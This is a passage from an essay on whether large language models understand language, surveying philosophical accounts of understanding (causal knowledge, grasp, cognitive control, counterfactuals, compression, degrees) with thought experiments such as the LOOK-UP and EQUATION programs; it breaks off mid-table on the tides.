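# Representation and Understanding in Large Language Models: What Understanding Means and Whether It Can Be Tested

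## What is being asked when we ask whether a language model understands?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which engineers set by training the network on enormous quantities of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The leading models converse on almost any subject and, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, match or exceed human scores on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. People need understanding to do these things. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the models have it too.

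*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes two camps. One holds that these networks truly understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level. The other holds that a model trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning, because it has no experience of the world. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt a tickle. Much of the disagreement is about what training does to a network and how much anyone can infer from that.

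### Training, and what it leaves open

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed list. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network receives some text and assigns a probability, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), to every token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", a good network assigns "be" a high probability. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this over text that often totals trillions of words. The finished network writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text.

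Pretraining produces a base model, which is not yet a chatbot. A base model "continues you" instead of answering, in the words of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, called posttraining. Engineers first train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. People then rank the model's own answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Many developers now add a stage in which the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test, and the training algorithm rewards success.

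Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot reason or understand because it only predicts tokens. They argue that this inference leaves out posttraining, which optimises the model for more than prediction, and that it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, defend the point about posttraining by comparing language models with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, the makers added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 began as a fluid for displacing water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the makers seem never to have reworked the basic product for that job, so on this view it remains a water displacer. A language model is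 like Play-Doh because posttraining reworks it for answering questions and giving advice.

The comparison proves less than it seems to, because training a model to imitate good responses still uses the next-token objective, only on different text, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for one training recipe. Preference rankings and checked answers do change what training rewards, but a product's purpose doesn't establish its capacities. It can exist to give advice without understanding that advice.

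Confusing objective with description is the more serious mistake. In an earlier paper, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner made the same charge against anyone who dismisses a model as "merely" statistics or linear algebra. A piano can likewise be described as a set of hammers striking strings, though it produces harmony, and a brain as a collection of firing neurons. Such a description rules out a capacity only if someone also shows that a system fitting the description could not have it. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as an opponent, replies that next-token prediction is simply an engineering fact about what these models do. That is true, but the fact concerns the form of the output. A network can predict what follows "347 + 586 =" by adding the numbers or by having memorised the line. The training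 objective rewards both, so it does not reveal which of them a given network does.

Exposing the fallacy removes one quick argument against the view that models understand, but it gives no reason to think that they do. Facts about design still matter, because mathematicians can prove that a given type of network cannot solve certain problems under given constraints. For most capacities, though, researchers have to study the trained model itself.

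### System and target

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) points out that the question has the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target. People who argue about whether "AI understands" often specify neither.

What it takes to understand something depends on what that thing is. Understanding English means knowing what its words and sentences mean, though some people might have only vocabulary or only grammar in mind. Understanding falling bodies means grasping how the distance fallen depends on time, gravity and air resistance. Understanding a patient may require seeing how things look from the patient's point of view. A model's consistent subject-verb agreement is therefore no reason to trust it with a patient.

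The question must also specify which system it is about. "Language models" may refer to a whole class of networks, one trained model with its weights fixed, or that model plus a search engine or a calculator. It may even refer to the model and the person prompting it as a single system, much as people credit the scientific community with understanding something that no single scientist fully understands. Verdicts about one of these do not carry over to another. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, recount a dispute over letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Models did well on them until researchers scrambled the order of the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Defenders answered that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which models of that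 period did badly unless they could run code. A model alone and a model with a code interpreter are different systems, so a failure by one is weak evidence about the other.

The best-known poll on the question shows how much the answers depend on what the question specifies. In 2022 Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked language-processing researchers whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Among the 327 respondents with at least two recent publications in the field, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer attributed this split to 480 people, which is the number who completed the survey. The question was about a hypothetical future model, and the surveyors deliberately left "understand" undefined. When they changed the model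 to one that also had access to data such as images and sensor readings, agreement rose to 67 percent.

That poll came before ChatGPT. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36 percent listed language understanding among the things that current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues read as a change of opinion since 2022. They may be right, but the earlier question was about what is possible in principle, and a respondent who leaves a box unticked has not asserted that the models understand. Only 29 percent of the same researchers agreed that current systems are intelligent. Opinions also differ by profession, at least on the related notion of knowledge. In the survey behind *Defining Knowledge* (2024), 34 percent of computer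 scientists said that language models know things now, compared with 11 percent of philosophers.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Filling in the blanks does not end the disagreement. Chen and colleagues show this with two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds and returns how far an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared.

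Suppose the input is 3 seconds. EQUATION returns ½ × 9.8 × 3² = 44.1 metres. LOOK-UP finds the row for 3 seconds and returns the distance the observer recorded there, say 43 metres, because air slowed the object a little. If the examiner marks answers against real falls, LOOK-UP is right and EQUATION is about a metre too high. On the imaginary test, LOOK-UP gets 83 percent of the questions right and EQUATION gets 76 percent.

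Two scientists look at the results. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects because it scored higher. Dr Decode thinks EQUATION does, because its formula captures something about how objects fall that is at best implicit in a table. They agree on both scores and on the contents of both programs. More runs of the same test would not settle this, because they disagree about how a score relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on the test is at least part of understanding, while Dr Decode thinks it is only an indirect sign of it.

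What constitutes understanding is distinct from what is evidence of it. A fever is evidence of an infection, but the infection consists in microbes multiplying in the body, and a patient can have either without the other. Anyone who cites a test result in this debate should say whether they are treating it as evidence of understanding or as what constitutes it, but often they don't.

Performance also differs from competence. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can panic and perform badly. Both happen with language models. BERT, an early model, scored close to humans on a test of argument comprehension, but researchers found that words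 such as "not" helped to give away the right answers. Mitchell and Krakauer report that BERT did no better than guessing once the researchers had removed those cues. Conversely, a model that answers wrongly when asked whether "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied" may still assign the correct sentence the higher probability, which shows a grammatical competence that the question format hid.

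Dr Benchmark has a problem even if understanding is an ability, because an ability is a competence, and a single score is evidence of that competence. Most researchers who use benchmarks seem to accept this in practice. They give a model a few hundred reasoning problems to learn about its reasoning in general, not about how it handles those particular problems.

### Four things understanding might depend on

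Chen and colleagues sort the possible answers into two core accounts and two extra requirements. They endorse none of them.

On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or processes. Dr Decode holds this view. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only instances of it. It is hard to say which internal properties count, and then to find them in a real network, where nobody has written out the formula in readable form.

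On an ability-based account, understanding consists in being able to do the right range of things, whatever goes on inside. Such an account can still rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP if it counts performance on new cases. Asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP fails if its table lists only whole seconds. A defender of abilities can use this difference without examining how either program works. It is still hard to say how far EQUATION's ability extends. It succeeds with heavy objects over short drops but would do badly with a feather, so its success might justify crediting it with an understanding of falling bodies in general, or only of falls in which air hardly matters.

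Either account can add a causal-history requirement, under which the representation or the ability must have come from the target in the right way. For example, an AI therapist might learn about a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another Alex, whom it has never met, might be so similar that sessions with her would have left the program in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the program understands only the Alex it has met is relying on history, because its internal state would be the same for either. LOOK-UP does rather well by this standard if its rows record real measurements, since they link it directly to real falls, though the target it might understand is narrow.

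Under an experience requirement, the system must also have some relevant conscious experience. This is most plausible for understanding a person or a feeling, since someone who has never grieved may be missing part of what grief is, however well they describe it. In the case of falling bodies, the requirement does not clearly distinguish between the two programs.

The choice among these accounts of understanding has practical consequences. Chen and colleagues imagine scientists disputing whether an AI system understands anxiety, which might bear on whether it should prescribe medication. One scientist points to its internal states, another to its test scores, and a third to its training history, while a fourth asks whether it feels anything. All four may have their facts right, but they will talk past one another unless they say which account they hold.

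### Representation

Much of the evidence about language models concerns what they represent. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, guides the system's behaviour because it does so, and can be wrong about it. Suppose a model must continue the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". If a pattern of activity inside the model stands for the subject being plural and leads it to write "are", the model represents the subject's grammatical number. If the pattern wrongly indicates a singular subject, the model writes "is", and we can trace the mistake to that pattern. This report later covers how to establish such a claim about a real network.

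A system can have representations in this sense and still, on most views, fail to understand. LOOK-UP's row for 3 seconds stands for a distance, determines the output, and is wrong if the observer misread the tape. But a thousand such rows do not include the fact that doubling the time quadruples the distance, and the program cannot derive it from them. Representing the right relation may not be enough either. A student might have Newton's law of gravitation encoded in their brain well enough to recite it, but misapply it in nearly every problem. Most teachers would say that this student does not yet understand the law.

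## What do philosophers mean by understanding?

Most philosophers would say that a student who recites Newton's law but misapplies it does not see how the law connects with the problems. Chen and colleagues treat it as common ground that to understand something is "to see how things hang together". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, find the same idea in Wittgenstein, who wrote of "seeing connections", and in the word "comprehension", from the Latin for "together" and "seize".

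Understanding takes more than knowing a single fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that you can know it is raining by looking out of a window, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. A single look would not be enough to understand the tides. Philosophers agree on little beyond this, and they dispute what "seeing" a connection involves and whether a person can understand something through a false account of it.

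### Three kinds of understanding

Understanding-why means grasping why something is so. Khalifa (2017), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, also calls this "explanatory understanding" and gives the example "Susan understands why the sky is blue." Someone who understands how the dinosaurs went extinct has the same kind of understanding, even though we describe it with "how" instead of "why".

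Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject or system, such as the tides or English law. Jonathan Kvanvig's examples, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, include the presidency and politics.

Linguistic understanding means knowing what words and sentences mean. *Meaning and understanding* (Rumfitt, 1998) describes an influential school which holds that questions about meaning are fundamentally questions about understanding. Its opponents explain meaning first, for instance in terms of truth or inference, and then treat understanding a sentence as recovering its meaning correctly.

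A person can have one kind of understanding without another. English speakers understand the sentence "The house burned down because of faulty wiring", but many could not explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. A chatbot's skill with that sentence is therefore at best evidence that it understands English. The accounts below mostly concern understanding-why, and philosophers developed them with people in mind.

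### Knowing why the house burned down

The oldest account treats understanding-why as knowledge of causes. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces it to Aristotle. On this account, if you know that your coffee spilled, you come to understand why when you learn that someone's knee bumped the table.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard objects with a story, which Grimm retells. A family comes home to find their house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy believes him, and the chief is right and reliable, so the boy knows why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that the boy does not understand why the house burned down, and that knowing the cause is therefore not enough for understanding.

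Sliwa (2014) maintains in *Understanding and Knowing* that a person understands why something is so if and only if they know why it is so. Ordinary speech gives good support to half of this claim, that nobody understands why without knowing why. If a surgeon reads an article about why a new hepatitis drug works, it sounds contradictory to say that she understands why the drug works but doesn't know why. The statement sounds just as bad after an "if", which Sliwa takes as a sign that the problem comes from the meanings of the words and not from a convention of conversation. But in the boy's case, "He knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't really understand why" sounds natural, so the same sort of evidence counts against the other half, that knowing why is enough for understanding why.

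According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sliwa responds that people in the boy's position do understand, though perhaps not a lot. Someone chopping onions seems to understand why their eyes are watering without knowing the chemistry, and if understanding always required knowing the mechanism, people would lack most of their everyday understanding. But a cook usually knows more than the bare cause, for example that stepping away from the onions will help, while the boy may know nothing comparable about wiring. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, rejects both halves of Sliwa's claim.

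Khalifa starts from science and reaches a view close to Sliwa's. On this view, to understand why something happens is to know a correct explanation of it, and scientists get such knowledge by testing explanations and rejecting the bad ones. Khalifa calls the abilities this takes "especially unspecial". The boy has begun to understand, but understanding comes in degrees, and the next section discusses how far he still has to go.

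Grimm keeps the ancient account but changes what the person has to know. You can learn from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and be assured by a mathematician that it is necessarily true, without seeing for yourself that the answer could not be anything else. Knowledge of causes has the same two forms. The boy accepts a true sentence about the wiring and the fire, while an electrician grasps the relation between them. Grimm holds that only this second form gives understanding. This answers Pritchard, but the answer depends heavily on what "grasp" means.

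### Being right by luck

A lucky guess is not knowledge, even when it is right. Kvanvig argues that someone who reaches the truth by luck can still understand, so understanding is not a kind of knowledge. Suppose you take a book from a shelf and learn why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Your book is accurate, but the others on the shelf are full of errors, and you could easily have picked one of those. Kvanvig thinks that your beliefs are too lucky to be knowledge, but that you still understand why the Comanche dominated, because your beliefs are true and you see how they fit together.

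Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, replies by distinguishing the quality of the book from the quality of the books around it. If the author invented everything and happened to be right, the reader does not understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, any more than the author did. If the author did careful research and only the neighbouring books are bad, the reader seems to understand, but also seems to know. Grimm borrows an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random and look up the capital of Austria. Only one book has the right answer. When Hawthorne asks which child knows the capital, people pick the one who read "Vienna", though that child was lucky. Sliwa makes the same point with a detective who surely knows who the murderer is, even though she notices the decisive clue only because a spider walks over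 it.

Grimm seems to be right about the invented book, and the case implies that understanding requires the right causal history. A language model would need both correct explanations and internal states that depend reliably on the facts, through the people who wrote its training text. If it assembled an explanation from careless sources and got it right by chance, it would not understand what it explained.

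The model would also need beliefs, because philosophers standardly take knowledge to involve true belief. Chen and colleagues point out that it is controversial whether current AI systems believe anything. They suggest extending the knowledge accounts to representations that have the same causal or explanatory content but are not beliefs. This would remove the need for belief, but believing an explanation means taking it to be true, and a system can represent an explanation without doing so. For example, a novelist who invents a cause for a fictional fire represents that cause in detail without believing it.

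### Grasping a correct explanation

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that you understand why something happens if and only if you grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. An explanation is a set of statements with a certain structure. For example, they might form an argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. To grasp the explanation, you have to grasp that each statement is true and that together they have this structure.

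Strevens argues that knowledge is not enough for understanding. Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws, which describe how planets orbit. Someone might know Newton's laws and know from a good teacher that Kepler's laws follow from them, but be unable to see how to derive them. This person knows every part of the explanation and knows that the parts fit together, but still does not understand why planets move as Kepler described.

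The main challenge comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who thinks that people can understand things without having an explanation. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky but be unable to explain why in words. Strevens replies that a person can grasp an explanation without being able to state it.

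Lipton's other, harder example is Galileo's argument that heavy objects cannot fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light object tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy object alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy object, so it should also fall faster. Lipton thinks that anyone who follows this argument understands why acceleration does not depend on mass, although the scientific explanation is quite different and comes from general relativity. Strevens answers that the argument relies on the physical intuition that tying objects together makes no difference to how they fall. If that intuition is part of the correct explanation, the reader has grasped some of that explanation; otherwise, the reader only has the impression of understanding. This reply is consistent, but it means that Galileo's readers could not have found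 out whether they understood until physicists worked out the explanation nearly three centuries later.

On the simple view, a language model's fluent explanation is poor evidence that it understands. The Kepler student could recite the explanation without understanding it, while the person with the orrery understands without being able to recite anything. To understand, the model would need internal states that stand for the parts of a correct explanation and how they fit together, and it would have to grasp them, whatever grasping is.

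### Being able to use the explanation

The philosopher Alison Hills tries to say what is missing from cases like the boy's by listing what a person who understands can do. Her own example is someone who learns from a trustworthy authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. Asked about fish, or about animals that farmers keep in better conditions, this person may draw a blank. Hills gives the name "cognitive control" to the abilities that would fill the gap. In the case of the fire, a person with cognitive control can:

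- follow someone else's explanation of how the wiring caused the fire;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude from the state of the wiring that a fire was likely;
- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, say from an overloaded extension lead in a neighbour's garage;
- given the fire, pick out the wiring as the reason for it;
- given a similar fire, pick out the reason for that one.

Strevens objects that some demands of this sort are too strong. Many people understand the tides but could never have worked out the explanation from the physics of gravity. He takes such an ability to be strong evidence of understanding, but not a condition of it. Hills can partly accommodate this objection, because following an explanation and restating it are much easier than inventing one. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge also requires abilities. For example, you know that a traffic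 light is red only if you would have noticed had it been green. So requiring abilities does not by itself distinguish understanding from knowledge, and Hills has to rely on the particular abilities on her list.

Hills also thinks that people cannot pass on understanding just by telling, because they cannot pass on skills that way. Grimm disagrees about simple cases. If I ask why you are late and you answer "traffic", I seem to understand at once, because I already know enough about traffic. Both points are relevant to language models, which get most of their information from what people have written. But training is closer to practising a skill than to hearing an answer, because it adjusts the network's weights until the network can produce suitable text itself.

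To meet Hills's standard, a model would have to do everything on the list, including the parts about similar cases, and do so for cases that are not already worked through in its training text. It would also need beliefs, because Hills requires the person to believe the explanation and be able to use it.

### What if things had been different?

Grimm once based another version of the fire case on his own car, a 1991 Volkswagen. None of the gauges worked, and in the story a mechanic says that the ignition switch is bad. Grimm has every reason to accept this but cannot see how a bad switch would stop a speedometer. He uses James Woodward's theory of causal explanation to say what is missing. Someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can answer the question "What if things had been different?" They can imagine changing one factor and work out what else would change and what would stay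 the same.

EQUATION, one of the falling-body programs from the previous section, can answer such questions about time, but it holds gravity fixed. On the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6 metres per second squared, an object falls roughly 7 metres in 3 seconds, but EQUATION would still return 44.1 metres. A version that took the strength of gravity as a second input would give the right distance on the Moon, and by Woodward's standard it would have a better claim to understand falling bodies.

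A reviewer of Grimm's paper pointed out that even the baffled driver can answer one such question, because he knows that with a good switch the gauges would have worked. Grimm is sympathetic and suggests that nobody can really accept that one thing happened because of another without some ability to answer such questions. That may well be true, but then this ability does not separate the boy from the electrician, who can just answer many more of them. Mathematics is also awkward for the account, because a theorem could not have been false, and it is unclear what it would mean to ask how things would have been if it were.

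These questions are useful because they do not rely on how well people think they understand. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than a sensation, and it holds that this ability mainly produces correct inferences about what would have happened if things had been different.

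To show this kind of understanding, a language model would have to work out correctly what follows when someone changes a factor. Books and websites contain answers to many "what if" questions, so a tester would need to ask about changes that nobody has written about.

### Representations that a thinker can alter, or that save space

Daniel Wilkenfeld has made two proposals that explain understanding in terms of both what is in a person's mind and what the person can do. According to the earlier one, you understand something if you have a mental representation of it that you could modify in small ways to make useful inferences about it or act on it effectively. What counts as useful depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Wilkenfeld with others who think that understanding gives people new mental abilities. Its example is a good car mechanic, who can make sense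 of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect another.

This explains why the boy falls short of understanding, since he has a sentence about wiring but nothing he could adjust to fit another house. The proposal handles truth less well. Ancient astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions, and they could adjust their model and use it to predict where a planet would appear. If prediction is what matters in the context, their representation was manipulable and useful, but most people would hesitate to say that they understood planetary motion.

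Wilkenfeld later proposed that understanding is a kind of compression. Wei (2026) explains the idea in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*. A person who understands has a compact representation from which they can recover the facts that matter, rather than a long list of separate facts. For example, EQUATION's short formula replaces any number of rows in LOOK-UP's table.

A shorter explanation is not always better. Wei imagines someone who considers four possible causes of a forest fire: lightning, arson, a campfire and a power line fault. They could combine the four explanations into one that covers whichever is true, but it would no longer tell them what caused this fire. A compression theory therefore has to specify which information the compact version must preserve.

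*Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens, 2024) presents another problem for the view that understanding is compression. Biologists often use models in which animals mate at random. Real animals tend to mate with their neighbours, so the models underestimate inbreeding. To correct for this, modellers enter a number smaller than the actual population, called the effective population. Strevens imagines a student who learns by rote which formula gives this number in which situation. The student correctly calculates how quickly variants of a gene will die out, but doesn't know why the model needs a number other than the actual population. The formulas are compact and yield the right facts, yet the student's understanding is limited. A defender of compression can reply that a list of formulas with instructions for use is still longer than the single idea behind them, so the student has not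 compressed as far as possible. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the student's ignorance of the reasons matters only because it leaves the student with a longer description than necessary.

Both proposals would require researchers to look inside a language model. Under the earlier one, they would need to find a representation that the model can adjust to handle altered cases. Under the later one, they would need to show that the model regenerates facts from something compact. The model's answers alone would not show this, since it could have memorised them. Neither proposal mentions belief, so researchers could apply either one without first settling whether models believe things.

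### Must understanding be true?

Knowledge is factive, which means that nobody can know something false. It is natural to think understanding is factive too. Grimm describes someone who finds the refrigerator warm and its cord unplugged, and concludes that it stopped because somebody pulled the plug. A short circuit had actually stopped it, and somebody pulled the plug afterwards because they feared a fire. This person does not understand why the refrigerator stopped, even if the explanation seems clear to them. Strevens gives the example of young-earth creationists, who believe a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow every step of their own account and feel entirely satisfied by it, but they do not understand how the canyon formed.

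Catherine Elgin, by contrast, uses examples from science to argue that falsehoods can contribute to understanding. Physics students learn about motion from blocks sliding down frictionless planes, which don't exist. Economists assume perfectly rational people. The ideal gas law leaves out the forces that molecules exert on one another at a distance. Scientists know these idealisations are false but understand the world better by using them. Elgin compares them to a paint sample in a hardware shop, which may differ slightly from the shade it stands for but is close enough to show a customer the colour. Angela Potochnik argues similarly that the world contains too many tangled causes for anyone to follow, so scientists pick out a few patterns and misrepresent the rest.

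Strevens replies that an idealisation is false only if you take it literally. When physicists set the forces between distant molecules to zero to explain why a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks, they are claiming, correctly, that those forces make no difference to that result. But an economic model that assumes perfect rationality is correct only if people's actual irrationality makes no difference to what the economist wants to explain, and Strevens adds that this is often far from obvious.

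The two sides are closer than they look, because both can deny that creationists understand. They disagree about whether the false part of a good model helps people to understand. Part of the disagreement comes from what each side wants to explain. Potochnik wants to explain the behaviour of a particular gas in a container in all its detail, which no idealised model fits exactly, while Strevens wants to explain a more abstract fact, such as that the gas expanded. For example, EQUATION ignores air, so it gives the wrong exact distance for the 3-second fall. But air hardly matters to why a heavy ball falls about four times as far in twice the time, so the formula is correct by Strevens's standard when that is the question. It is incorrect by either standard for a feather, because air greatly affects how a feather falls.

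People can also understand theories that are entirely false. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. A historian can understand phlogiston theory very well, but the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion. Strevens calls the historian's achievement "understanding with", which means using a theory to explain things as they would be if the theory were true, or at least following such explanations. Language models learn from much fiction, superseded science and error. A model might understand phlogiston theory in this sense, but that would be no reason to credit it with understanding fire. A model's simplifications also need not count against it, as long as what it leaves out makes no difference to the question.

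### What "grasp" adds

Nearly every account in this section uses the word "grasp" or something like it. Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, complains that philosophers usually leave "to the imagination" what grasping involves. Grasping must be more than agreeing that something is true. Suppose a teacher takes you through a proof and you accept each step on trust. You may also accept on trust a dozen further remarks about how the steps connect, and still not see why the theorem holds.

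For the same reason, it is hard to analyse grasp as having an extra piece of information. Strevens considers the suggestion that the biology student needs only a definition of "effective population". But the student could memorise the definition without knowing how to use it. The student would have to grasp the definition too, so grasp would still be unexplained. Besides, dog owners can grasp an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell, even though hardly any of them could define a dog.

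In 2013 Strevens did not analyze grasp any further. He called it the basic relation that makes a mind familiar with the world, and thought that its nature might be the deepest question in philosophy. He also described someone who grasps that the cat is on the mat as "entirely conscious" of the cat and the mat. If being conscious in this way is essential to grasp, then grasp requires experience, which a later section discusses.

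By 2024 Strevens had concluded that you grasp a property to the extent that you can recognise instances of it. The block on the frictionless plane is again an example. Gravity pulls it straight down, but it slides along the slope because the slope also pushes on it, at right angles to the surface, and the two forces combine. Beginners find this push hard to believe in because the slope appears to be doing nothing. Some learn to draw the arrow for this force correctly on slopes but could not say where else such a force acts. They have a little grasp of it, as Strevens says of the biology student. A student who also recognises the force when a ladder leans against a wall has a firmer grasp.

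This account turns a metaphor into something researchers could investigate. So far it covers mainly simple properties, whereas the boy in the fire story is missing the causal relations that hold an explanation together. Strevens expects the account to extend to those relations. Applying it to a language model also raises the question of what counts as recognising something, because a model that works only with text can at most pick out a dog from a description, while a dog owner knows one on sight.

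Grimm prefers to allow that knowledge can include grasping. He suggests that some beliefs are "thicker" than others because they combine agreement with seeing how things must be. Hills and Woodward instead account for grasping as a set of abilities, with no further act of grasping left to explain. The choice between these accounts affects what to look for in a language model, as the table shows.

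| Account of understanding-why | What a language model would need | Does it need beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the cause or explanation | A correct explanation that it got in a reliable way | Yes |
| Knowing the causal relation itself | A grasp of how the cause produces the effect, beyond a true sentence about it | Yes |
| Grasping a correct explanation | States that stand for the parts of the explanation and how they fit, and a grasp of both | Left open |
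| Cognitive control | The ability to follow, restate and apply the explanation, in this case and in similar ones | Yes |
| "What if" questions | Correct answers about what would change if a factor were different | No |
| Manipulable representation | A representation that it can alter to make useful inferences | No |
| Compression | A compact representation from which it recovers the facts that matter | No |

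## How complete must a grasp be to count as understanding?

Khalifa would say that the boy whose house burned down has begun to understand the fire, because he knows that faulty wiring caused it. Wei describes Khalifa's scale, which runs from minimal understanding, through everyday understanding and a typical scientist's understanding, to an ideal limit. The boy is at the bottom. To reach the next level on Wei's version, he would also need to explain how faulty wiring starts a fire, for instance by a loose connection heating up until something near it catches. An electrician could do that, and a fire investigator might be higher still.

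Understanding comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no verdict on whether someone understands needs a threshold, and that threshold varies with the setting. Wei's example is a child who says that the Earth orbits the Sun because the Sun's gravity keeps it going around. In a classroom, that child may count as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. The same answer would not be enough in an undergraduate astrophysics seminar, and an undergraduate who satisfied the seminar could still fall short among experts. "Tall" works in a similar way, since a height of 1.8 metres is tall for a schoolchild but not for a professional basketball player. Two people with different thresholds can therefore disagree about whether a language model understands something while agreeing about everything the model does.

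### Measuring down from the ideal

*Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp, 2015) starts from the idea that someone who knew everything about a phenomenon would understand it as well as anyone could. Kelp argues that philosophers have been wrong to start by looking for the minimum grasp that counts as understanding, because they tend to set it too high and exclude ordinary cases.

Kelp argues that understanding requires connecting facts as well as knowing them. Suppose a drop of liquid turns a piece of blue litmus paper red. Someone knows that this happened, that acids and only acids turn the paper red, that the liquid is an acid, and that the paper changed colour for that reason. But they heard each fact from a different person in a different language, and have not yet put the facts together. Kelp judges that this person has little or no understanding of what happened, and that hearing more facts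 in more languages would not help. He therefore describes maximal understanding as "fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge", where a person's beliefs are based on one another in the way that the facts support and explain one another.

The closer people come to this ideal, the better they understand. An ordinary statement such as "She understands litmus paper" is true if she comes close enough for the task set by the context. She must know enough that she would probably succeed at that task if she had the other skills it needs. Kelp includes the condition about other skills because a dyslexic student may understand the material and still be unable to show it in an exam. In *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding* (2017), Kelp adds that teachers discussing a school test might say an eight-year-old understands human evolution, but a committee hiring a biology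 professor would not.

Kelp has no full measure of distance from the ideal, and admits it. The 2017 paper offers only a rule for some comparisons. Write β for a person's beliefs about a phenomenon, κ for the part of their knowledge that affects how well they understand it, and γ for the connections between the things they know. Person 1 understands the phenomenon better than person 2 if

β₂ ⊆ β₁, κ₂ ⊂ κ₁ and γ₂ ⊆ γ₁.

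In words, person 1 has all of person 2's beliefs, knowledge and connections, and some further knowledge. This is hard to dispute, but it can't be used to compare two people when each knows something the other doesn't, as is usual. Philosophers also disagree about what ideal understanding requires. Hubert and Malfatti (2022), for example, argue in *Towards Ideal Understanding* that it requires truth and intelligibility, among other things, but not grasping.

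### A good enough model of what depends on what

Dellsén, in *Beyond Explanation*, replaces the body of knowledge with a model. For him, to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. Most of these relations are causal, but some are not. For example, Xanthippe's becoming a widow depended on Socrates' death but was not caused by it.

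You can picture such a model as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A missing arrow shows that one thing makes no difference to another. Someone who learns that a falling object's mass makes no difference to its acceleration has improved their model, even if they cannot yet explain why.

Accuracy and comprehensiveness can conflict. If a modeller adds a rough guess about air resistance to EQUATION, the program covers more of what affects a fall but may describe it less accurately. On Dellsén's account, people can gain understanding by giving up a little accuracy for a lot of comprehensiveness, or the reverse, which helps explain why scientists learn from idealised models. How good the model has to be overall and which parts of it matter both depend on context. A physician, a psychologist and an ecologist who discuss human mating each need to get different dependencies right.

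### An invented example: two systems and the tides

Suppose the tides depend on six things, and two imaginary systems, ORBIT and HARBOUR, each capture some of them. The table gives invented weights for how much each of the six things might matter to a physics teacher and to a harbour master who has to bring ships in safely.

| What the tides depend on | Captured by | Weight for the teacher | Weight for the harbour master |
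|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, which raises two bulges of water | ORBIT | 40 | 5 |
| The Earth's rotation carries each coast past both bulges | ORBIT | 25 | 10 |
| The Moon moves along its orbit, so high tide comes about 50 minutes later each day | HARBOUR | 10 | 15 |
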